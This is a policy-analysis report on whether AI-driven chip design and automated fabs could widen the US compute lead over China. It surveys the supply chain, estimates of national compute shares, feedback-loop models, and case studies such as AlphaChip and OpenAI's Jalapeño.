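# Automated chip design and chip production as a way to widen a national lead in AI computing power

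## How AI chips are made, who leads, and the argument that the lead will grow

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models, measured in chips or operations per second. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and governments now treat AI chips as strategic goods. The United States has by far the most compute, followed by China. Some forecasts of advanced AI predict that this gap will widen because the country with the best AI will use it to design better chips, and then to build chip factories and the robots that staff them.

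Here, the leader is the country or bloc with more compute and better AI, and the laggard is the one behind it. In late 2026, the leader is the United States and its allies, and the laggard is China. A compute lead is the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's. If the leader has ten million chips and the laggard has one million, and both double their stock, the absolute difference grows from nine million to eighteen million, but the lead stays at ten to one.

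### From architecture to data centre

Engineers at a design company begin with an AI chip's architecture. They set the requirements, choose the circuit's blocks and specify how the blocks connect. They design some blocks themselves and license others. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from an AI policy think tank, designers repeatedly revise the specification to balance cost against performance. The largest designers are four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese company, Huawei. By late 2025 the five had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

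In the next step, logic design, engineers write a detailed abstract model of the circuit, which specifies what each part computes but not where it sits on the silicon. They then turn the model into a physical layout with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates the circuit and helps them trade off performance, power consumption and ease of manufacture. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, lists the EDA tools of two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, among the chokepoints of the supply chain. Huawei wants to replace American EDA software with its own. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington considers this harder than replacing Android, which Huawei has already done, because EDA developers have to start almost from scratch.

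A chip's layout is designed for one manufacturing process, so the fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) gives the designers a kit with the information they need about that process. As the design develops, engineers check it by running simulations, scanning its code for errors and constructing formal proofs about parts of its logic. When they are satisfied, they send the finished design files to the fab, a step called tape-out. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, which bases this figure on conversations with people who know the process. As a rough check, IAPS notes that Google put successive generations of its TPU chips into use 27, 15 and 15 months apart, though the design periods may have overlapped.

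Specialised machines use the design files to make photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers, typically 300 mm across. For each layer, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through the mask, develop the coating and etch away whatever it no longer protects. This cycle forms the transistors first, then the metal wiring above them. A contaminant or a faulty machine can spoil chips at many of the hundreds of steps, so fabs closely watch their yield (the percentage of chips without defects). Machines already do almost all of this work, while engineers and technicians supervise, maintain and improve the process.

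TSMC of Taiwan fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona now makes chips on a 4-nanometre process, and TSMC plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways* reports that the rest of the toolmaking industry is also concentrated, mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has to work without EUV machines and mass-produces chips on a 7-nanometre process.

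High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside the logic die, which does the computing. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds of the four American designers' component costs at the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024. Those four companies took nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. They took only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could still get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. According to CNAS, by May 2026 logic wafers had become scarce too, and chip production had overtaken electric power as the tightest limit on new compute.

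Packaging plants cut the wafer into dies, test them and encase the good ones. TSMC does the difficult part itself for most AI chips, using a process called CoWoS, which mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one such package. The four American designers use roughly 80–85% of CoWoS capacity. Conventional packaging and testing is more widely spread, and China is stronger there. MacroPolo names ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China as the dominant firms.

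Manufacturers then assemble the finished chips into servers, and data-centre operators mount the servers in racks and connect them to power and cooling. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so chips go unused without enough electricity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

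No country has every part of the AI chip supply chain. The United States' strengths are chip design, EDA software, some of the toolmaking and ownership of the data centres, but it depends on allies for fabrication, most of the memory and EUV lithography.

### How large the lead is

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. The calculation uses the chips' specifications rather than their measured performance, and most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval whose upper end is about twice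 its lower end.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, has the latest estimate of national shares. Using customs records and domestic production figures, it finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The United States therefore leads China by about seven to one, without counting its allies.

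An older measure compares countries by the computing power of the large clusters located in them. By this measure, Epoch AI put the United States' share at about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China's at 15%. The two sets of figures don't show a trend because their methods differ. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

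Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale inside China, and the results overlap substantially. The median would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world stock at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%. That is close to the customs-based figure, though the Chinese and world totals may not refer to the same date.

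Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, without weighting the chips by performance. This three-to-one ratio understates the American lead in computing power, because American chips are on average more powerful. The projection also assumed deliveries to China under export rules that kept changing. Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one of its AI companies to match the American ones. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

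Yearly output is much more lopsided than the existing stock. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. Epoch AI based the Huawei estimate mainly on how many chips each available source of memory could support (Chinese-made memory, stockpiled foreign HBM and smuggled HBM).

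Neither Nvidia nor Huawei represents its whole country. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so the advantage in output belongs to the bloc more than to the United States. Nvidia also has large American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the full year.

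China's share of the stock of AI chips is larger than its share of new output because it has also imported chips, legally and illegally. More imports could quickly raise its share of the stock. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that American exports of three million H200s (an older Nvidia chip) in 2026 would give China an amount of AI computing power that it could not produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

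The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has tightened the rules repeatedly, and it partly loosened them in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the United States and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, such as EUV machines, and of components, such as logic dies and HBM.

Meanwhile, the world's total AI computing power is rising fast without robot-built fabs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures. An AI-driven acceleration in hardware would have to show up as growth beyond the existing trend.

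### Three feedback loops

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion".

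Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide this process according to what the AI improves. Their essay, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), came out in March 2025 from a research institute in Oxford, and it distinguishes three loops:

- **Software loop.** AI improves AI algorithms, training data and other software, which gives better AI, with no change in hardware. The central example is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies. The main delay is the training of a new model, about three months.
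- **Chip technology loop.** AI improves the quality of each chip. The central example is AI doing all the cognitive research and development work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the other semiconductor companies. Better chips then come out of the same number of factories, the AI that trains and runs on them becomes more capable, and it does the next round of chip research. It takes months to bring a new technology into the fabs and many months to print a stock of new chips.
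- **Chip production loop.** AI and robots increase the number of chips. In the full version robots mine and transport the raw materials, build the fabs and operate them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots. New fabs take years to build.

The chip technology loop includes everything before tape-out, as well as the research behind TSMC's manufacturing processes and ASML's machines. A fab can often make a new architecture with an existing process, but a new process requires changes inside the fab.

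Forethought expects automation to reach software first, chip technology second and chip production last. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate software research, and they have direct access to their own workflows. Semiconductor researchers work outside these companies, much of their knowledge is unwritten and passed from master to apprentice, and they have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production also requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. Each stage of automation would continue as the next began.

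A feedback loop produces accelerating progress only if doubling the inputs (such as researchers or robots) more than doubles the output, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the loop is weaker, automation speeds up progress at first, but progress may then slow down again. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that each of the two hardware loops meets this condition.

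Revenue from AI chips could also pay for more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run can do the work of a human knowledge worker. The chip would earn far more than it costs, and its owners would spend the proceeds on more chips and use their AI workers to speed up chip production. The article suggests that the algorithmic feedback loop might transform the economy in months, while other loops may take five to twenty years.

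The loops also involve different countries. Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States. Adding chip technology would bring in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which hold other parts of the supply chain. Once chip production matters too, China and the Gulf states may play a large part, because they combine a strong industrial base with more permissive regulation.

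### The argument in five premises

A faster hardware loop does not by itself give any country a larger lead, but policy writers in Washington have supplied part of the argument that it could. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of CNAS argues that the nation with the strongest compute base can train the most advanced systems, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that lead to further breakthroughs. Egan writes that these advantages will probably reinforce themselves, making it increasingly hard for other nations to close the gap. Harithas similarly describes American strategy as using export controls to choke China's supply of compute and industrial policy at home to widen the absolute gap.

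Combined with the two hardware loops, this becomes an argument with five premises:

1. AI can do most of the research and design work that goes into better chips.
2. That work soon yields much more compute. The improvement has to be large, and it has to get through tape-out, fabrication and packaging and into data centres in quantity.
3. AI and robots can also speed up the building of fabs and of the machines inside them.
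4. Gains of this kind enlarge a lead and do not merely preserve it, which means that the leader's compute grows by a larger factor than the laggard's.
5. The laggard cannot offset the gains with its own factories or by copying the leader's technology.

If robots turn out to be of little use in building fabs, a weaker form of the argument still holds, since a leader could still get better chips out of its existing factories. But the argument depends on the leader gaining more than other countries. If better designs and faster construction raised every country's compute by the same factor, the leader's relative lead would not change.

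The following sections test each premise in turn, and then ask whether the gains would come soon enough to matter.

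## How much of chip design AI can now do

Premise 1 is that AI can do most of the research and design work behind better chips. Whether it can depends on how much people leave to it. Engineers may define a single step, such as arranging blocks on the silicon, and let a program search for a better result. They may choose the architecture and have AI agents write, check and lay out the circuits. Or they may let the AI decide what kind of chip to build. The evidence is strong for single steps, growing for implementing an architecture that people chose, and limited for choosing the architecture. All of it concerns work before tape-out, and none of the cases below involves research on TSMC's manufacturing processes or ASML's machines, which the premise also covers.

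Bringing a leading-edge chip to market takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the start-up Verkor. Reuters gives roughly two years for a custom chip (*Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip*, 2026). Engineers spend much of that time writing register-transfer level (RTL) code, an abstract model of the circuit, usually in the language Verilog. They spend even more effort checking the code, which is called verification and accounts for over half of total spending, by common estimates cited in *Design Conductor*. Unlike a software bug, which can be patched after release, a chip bug may require another tape-out (sending a revised design for manufacture), at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

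### Better results on a single step

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens added machine learning to their chip design tools in the early 2020s. The tools take an existing circuit and a set of targets, try many ways of laying it out, and learn from earlier runs. By 2024 Cadence and Synopsys had announced that customers had completed hundreds of chips with these tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Engineers still set the constraints, read the results and decide what to try next.

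Google's AlphaChip is the best-known system of this kind. It does floorplanning, the step that fixes where the large blocks of a circuit go. A good floorplan keeps the wires short and avoids crowding them, but there are far too many possible arrangements to try them all. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, turned the problem into a kind of board game. The program places one large block at a time, usually a block of memory, on a grid. A neural network reads the circuit as a graph, with the components as nodes and the wires as links between them, and assigns a probability to each free position. After the last large block, a conventional algorithm fills in the small logic cells, and the program receives a single score:

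score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The weights λ and γ determine how much crowded wiring and crowded cells count against a layout. The three terms are quick approximations, because a full run of the EDA tools after every attempt would take too long. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network so that placements with high scores become more likely. Google also trained the network on older blocks first, so that it could apply what it had learned to new ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area.

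In 2024 Google DeepMind said it had used AlphaChip in the previous three generations of Google's TPU. Other researchers had by then spent years disputing whether it was better than older methods. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code. They compared the result with human layouts, a commercial tool from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The commercial tool generally produced better layouts, and simulated annealing generally got better scores. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, argued that Google's *Nature* paper had withheld information needed to reproduce its results, and that the method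 was slower and worse than existing software.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on older blocks, used one-twentieth as many processes to generate practice placements and half as many GPUs, stopped training before it converged, and tested on circuits unlike those in modern chips. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier designs was the method's main novelty. But Google's best results are on proprietary TPU blocks that outsiders can't test, so nobody outside the company knows whether AlphaChip beats a good commercial tool, or by how much.

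The answer matters less for premise 1 than the long dispute might suggest, because a program that only equals an expert still saves the expert's time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, a post by an investor in the start-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, credits AlphaChip with showing that floorplanning can take hours instead of months. However, floorplanning is only one step in chip design, and AlphaChip starts from a circuit that people have already designed.

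Language models have since made it possible to optimise the circuits themselves. In Google's AlphaEvolve, models propose changes to code and automatic tests select the best ones. The system simplified the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) counts this as one of only two examples of language models designing hardware for AI accelerators. Here too, engineers had already decided what the circuit should compute, so it was easy to check whether a smaller version was still correct.

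### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The best evidence that AI can help turn a human-designed architecture into a working chip comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which designs custom chips for several technology companies, and announced it in June 2026. It is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models to answer users' requests. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design it for training.

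OpenAI (2026) claims that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development cycle for any advanced high-performance chip of its type. The figure depends on the starting point. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), when OpenAI presented the chip in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference, it counted the nine months from the first RTL code and dated the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the start of design work in mid-2024 and tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. The nine months therefore began around February 2025, and the team took roughly a year to get from concept to tape-out.

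A custom chip designed from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. If that norm starts at the concept, which seems the most natural reading, Jalapeño was 6 to 12 months faster. The saving is 2 to 8 months if the norm starts at the first hiring, and 9 to 15 months if it starts at the first RTL code.

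OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping to explore possible implementations and shorten the cycles of design, measurement and verification. According to ServeTheHome's report on the talk, the team used an internal OpenAI model together with XLS, a hardware description language, and kept making major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. On an ordinary project, a late change forces engineers to redo and recheck the work that depends on it. If AI makes that rework easy, a team can settle its specification during the design work instead of completing it first.

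But the project had other advantages. Tom's Hardware also attributes the speed to Broadcom's reuse of much of its logic across customers' chips. OpenAI credits both its own models and Broadcom's skill in implementation. Shan and colleagues take the timeline as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally strong team. A first-generation chip also has no older software to support. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, explained in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the team wanted to avoid unnecessary risks. It chose AMD processors to run alongside Jalapeño because it considered Nvidia's new ones less mature.

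AI's effect on circuit quality is easier to isolate than its effect on the schedule, because OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human versions. At Hot Chips it reported improvements over the human baseline of 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator, which adds up results. It is unclear from coverage of the talk how these figures combine or select among power, performance and area. The effect shrinks at larger scale, where AI assistance reduced the area of the whole matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10% and the area of the vector units by 8%. Since these units are only part of the die, the saving on the complete chip must be smaller than 10%. Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind the comparison, though it said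 that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power use than the initial ones.

Jalapeño's overall performance is impressive, but AI-designed circuits can explain only a little of it. On InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI measured these advantages in peak work per watt:

| Model | Comparison chip | Jalapeño's work per watt, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
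| GPT-OSS 120B | Nvidia GB200 | about 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia GB300 | about 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | Nvidia GB300 | about 1.5 times |

OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives throughput per package, on which Jalapeño compares less well. It does about 11% more work than the GB200 on the first model, and 17% and 23% less than the GB300 on the other two. Each of those Nvidia packages contains two large compute dies, however, while Jalapeño's contains one. Work per watt and work per chip will need to be considered separately when electricity and chip production limit total compute to different degrees.

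In the DeepSeek comparison, both chips generated one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nvidia's chip can also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together. When Nvidia's chip used this method, Jalapeño's advantage fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues consider any comparison with the GB200 and GB300 somewhat unfair, since Jalapeño will compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which use the same generation of memory, HBM4. They still found Jalapeño ahead of Rubin in output per megawatt and about level in output per dollar. They watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests also used single requests, which are easier to optimise for than the long exchanges of AI agents.

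OpenAI attributes the gains mainly to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models, and people made those architectural choices. An 8 to 10% reduction in the area of some units could not by itself make a chip do 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt, though faster iteration may have helped the engineers make better decisions.

Deployment has barely begun, if at all. In August OpenAI planned to start by the end of 2026, and Axios reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems this year. Tom's Hardware described the chip as deployed internally, but Shan and colleagues wrote in August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. They expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. On that schedule, large volumes would arrive about two years after the November 2025 tape-out. On 1 December Reuters'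 *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a leased data centre. OpenAI has also sent the fab a revised version, which SemiAnalysis says improves performance per watt by about 25%, so the nine months produced a first working version but did not finish the design work.

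### Designs with less human help

Verkor and another start-up, Architect Labs, claim much more autonomy than OpenAI does, but their designs are much smaller, and neither company has reported a manufactured chip.

Verkor's system, Design Conductor, uses commercial language models as agents that write code and operate EDA tools. In its first published test, people gave it a 219-word document asking for a simple processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. It returned a complete layout after 12 hours. The agents first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then wrote the Verilog for each module along with tests. To find bugs, they ran programs on the assembled design in simulation and compared the results, step by step, with those of Spike, a software model of how a RISC-V processor should behave. In one case, the processor jumped to a new instruction but failed to discard one it had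 already fetched, which wrote a wrong value into the processor's internal memory. The agents used the simulation record to trace the error to that failure. Once the tests passed, they ran the layout tools, read the timing reports and changed the design to make it faster.

The processor reaches 1.48 GHz, slightly below the requested 1.6 GHz, and Krishna and colleagues compare its performance with a 2011 Intel Celeron's. Its layout, without caches, covers about 2,800 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware estimates Jalapeño's compute die at around 840 square millimetres, some 300,000 times as large. The layout also uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process rather than a process that a fab offers, so Verkor would have to redo the physical design before anyone could make the chip.

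In this test, the models sometimes treated Verilog like ordinary software, although it describes circuits that operate in parallel. At one point an agent assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter delay in the chip. It could correct such errors only because the timing tools gave it accurate feedback. The request also had to be very exact. When it left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a significantly worse processor. Some people in the industry suspected that the models had seen openly available RISC-V designs during training, which would have made the task easier.

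Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call that suspicion specious in *Design Conductor 2.0*, but their second test largely avoids it. In May 2026, using models released in April, they asked the system to design hardware that implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing a language model's working memory. They knew of no existing hardware design for it. The system worked for 80 hours and produced VerTQ, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. The agents planned the structure, wrote and tested the modules, and laid the design out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

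This is much closer to a real AI chip than the first processor. It is still a block that sits between a main processor and its memory, with a clock that runs at 125 MHz, and Verkor intends it for cars, drones and robots. Because Verkor had few simulation servers, the agents could test a complete language model with only 64 tokens of context, whereas real uses involve thousands. The agents found and fixed at least one numerical error, in a unit that approximated exponentials too coarsely.

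Verkor estimates that the second version, which came about five months after the original experiment, can handle tasks 80 times larger than the first could, so judgements about what these systems can't do may quickly go out of date. However, both reports come from a company that sells the technology, and they present selected designs instead of a success rate over all attempts.

Architect Labs announced a more ambitious result in August 2026. Two human architects wrote a specification for Redwood, an accelerator for robots and other small devices. An AI system then generated the RTL, tests, formal proofs and low-level software in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification, according to *Redwood* (2026). When the architects changed the specification, the system verified the new version and had it running on hardware in under 48 hours. This faster turnaround for changes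 may be the more important result, since development teams often revise their designs.

Redwood runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz, and Architect Labs has not taped it out. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the company used measurements from the FPGA to project how a version on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would perform. It compared that projection with a real Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, and calculated that Redwood would have 3.4 times the performance per watt. An actual chip could do worse, because a projection can miss problems that appear only in the final layout or in silicon. In the same week, Nvidia announced a much faster successor to the Jetson, due in the first half of 2027.

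*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one person, working evenings and weekends for five weeks, used a fleet of AI agents to develop a small chip design that reached tape-out. The design went to a community shuttle, a service that puts many customers' small circuits on the same wafer to share the cost. The project shows that an individual with consumer AI products can now complete the whole sequence of steps. It provides little evidence about whether the same approach would work for a reticle-sized AI processor (one as large as a lithography machine can print at once), where hundreds of blocks have to work together and meet limits on power and heat.

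### Measured performance on design and verification

Start-ups publish their successes, so benchmarks would be a better guide to how often AI agents fail, but the available ones mostly use small tasks. A controlled study on CVDP, one of the main benchmarks, which consists of Verilog design problems, found that agents that loop through writing and testing code without much structure can do worse than a model that makes one attempt with a careful prompt. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey that cites this study, adds that few researchers have evaluated such methods on AI accelerators, and that it is largely unknown how well they carry over to those chips' memory systems and arithmetic units.

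Verification limits how much time AI can save overall. Suppose verification takes half of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even if the other work took no time, the project would still take half as long as before. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason to automate the entire design flow.

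According to *AgentDV* (2026), functional verification is still highly manual and iterative. The paper describes a system for a 2026 contest in which an agent receives the RTL, a plain-language description and a map of the chip's control registers, and must verify the design without help. The agent writes tests, discards those that don't run, measures which parts of the design the rest exercise, and writes more tests for the parts they miss.

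AI can already do some narrow chip-design tasks at very low cost. *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026) tested AI agents on four designs that use AMBA, a family of standards for connecting the parts of a chip. The agents built test environments for about $1 each, reached at least 0.95 on the paper's main measure, and exposed hidden bugs in two of the four reference designs. Giving the model a structured diagnosis of each fault produced about 15 times as much per dollar as giving it the tools' raw output.

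These buses follow published standards that clearly define correct behaviour. A new AI chip has no such standard for the interactions between its parts, so somebody has to decide what the tests should look for. High test coverage does not prove that a design is correct either. In Redwood, every block reached 95% coverage, which means that the tests and proofs exercised nearly all of what the developers had chosen to measure. A design can still contain an error in the remaining 5%, in the interaction between two blocks, or in the specification.

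Faster generation also gives people more to review, and Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck in using Design Conductor 2.0. Their only remedy so far is for engineers to think through the constraints on power, performance and area before the agents start. A company could save more time by trusting the agents and reviewing less, but it first needs good evidence that they are reliable, because a tape-out puts tens of millions of dollars at stake.

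### Architecture, and the time that AI saves

No published case shows an AI choosing the architecture of a leading AI chip. Engineers chose the architecture for Jalapeño, and Nvidia distinguishes its internal tools from autonomous chip design, according to Tom's Hardware. Architect Labs says its system can explore architectures but has not given details, and people wrote the specification for Redwood.

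VerTQ comes closest to doing an architect's work. Its agents decided how to divide the accelerator into stages and spread it over the FPGA's separate dies, and they invented a unit for calculating exponentials. But the request had already proposed placing the block in front of the memory and specified the algorithm, the target FPGA and the clock rate. Krishna and colleagues found that the system sometimes aimed for too high a clock frequency and proposed complicated changes where a simple adjustment to the layout settings would do, which are errors an architect has to avoid. For a commercial AI chip, the architect must also guess which models customers will run in two or three years, which simulation can't check.

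Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead authors, aims to automate everything from architecture to physical layout. Its investor Sequoia Capital imagines design taking days instead of two to three years. Both are still goals. Verkor predicts, more modestly, that expert teams using its system will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. Established designers may have an advantage. Nvidia, for example, trains specialised models on its own RTL and engineering documents, which neither start-ups nor EDA companies can see.

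It is hard to determine how much time AI saves today, because companies don't design the same chip both with and without it. OpenAI published human baselines for individual circuits but none for the schedule. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), from a Chinese group, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It describes a program that derived a working processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs in under five hours, while a human-designed processor with the same behaviour took about 5,000 hours of labour. This thousandfold saving can't be carried over to a modern accelerator, because it compares machine time with human labour and the chip was only about as fast as an Intel 80486SX from the early 1990s.

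The most reasonable estimate is that OpenAI saved 6 to 12 months on Jalapeño, out of a normal 18 to 24. AI, Broadcom's existing logic, a large budget and cautious engineering choices all contributed. If AI accounts for half of the saving, it saved three to six months. Its true share could be well above or below half, and will probably rise, since OpenAI began the design with models much weaker than those it has now. As of late 2026, AI can do a large and growing part of the work of implementing a chip, but the evidence does not yet show that it can do most of the design work on the chips that matter for a compute lead.

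## How much extra compute better chip technology yields

Premise 2, that AI's work on chips soon yields much more compute, depends on whether research keeps producing gains after the easy improvements are gone. It also depends on how much the better chips add to the total compute of the millions of older ones already running.

### Returns to research

The usual measure of returns is a number called r. It is the number of times output doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If twice as much cumulative research makes chips four times as good, r is 2. In general:

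chip quality = constant × (cumulative research)^r

The loop therefore accelerates if and only if r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example with r = 2. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Input then grows by 1%. At 400 units of input, output is 80 and growth is 2%. At 800 units, output is 320 and growth is 4%.

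Each doubling of inputs takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is half as long if r = 2, just as long if r = 1, and about 1.4 times as long if r = 0.5.

Forethought starts from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an earlier model of how quickly AI might advance. Evidence in that report suggests that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has recently produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. Forethought then makes several rough adjustments to this figure, which it calls r. It assumes that thinking is 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to about 3. Better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of the same one, which Forethought thinks might double r to about 6. It then cuts r to about 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easiest ideas. It lowers r further, without giving a number, in deference to experts who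 believe that today's technology is close to its limits.

Forethought therefore considers r to be "comfortably above 1" and puts the probability that the chip technology loop accelerates by itself at very roughly 65%. This estimate sets aside regulation and other human constraints. The probability rises to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, because Forethought adds their values of r. If software research had an r of 0.7, chip technology would need an r of only 0.3 for the sum to reach the threshold of 1.

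The assumed 60% share matters less than one might expect. With a starting value of 5 and no bonus for more capable models, r would fall below 1 only if thinking made up less than a fifth of the inputs. Multiplying 5 by 0.6 also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of laboratories, wafers and machines, and this assumption matters more than the share.

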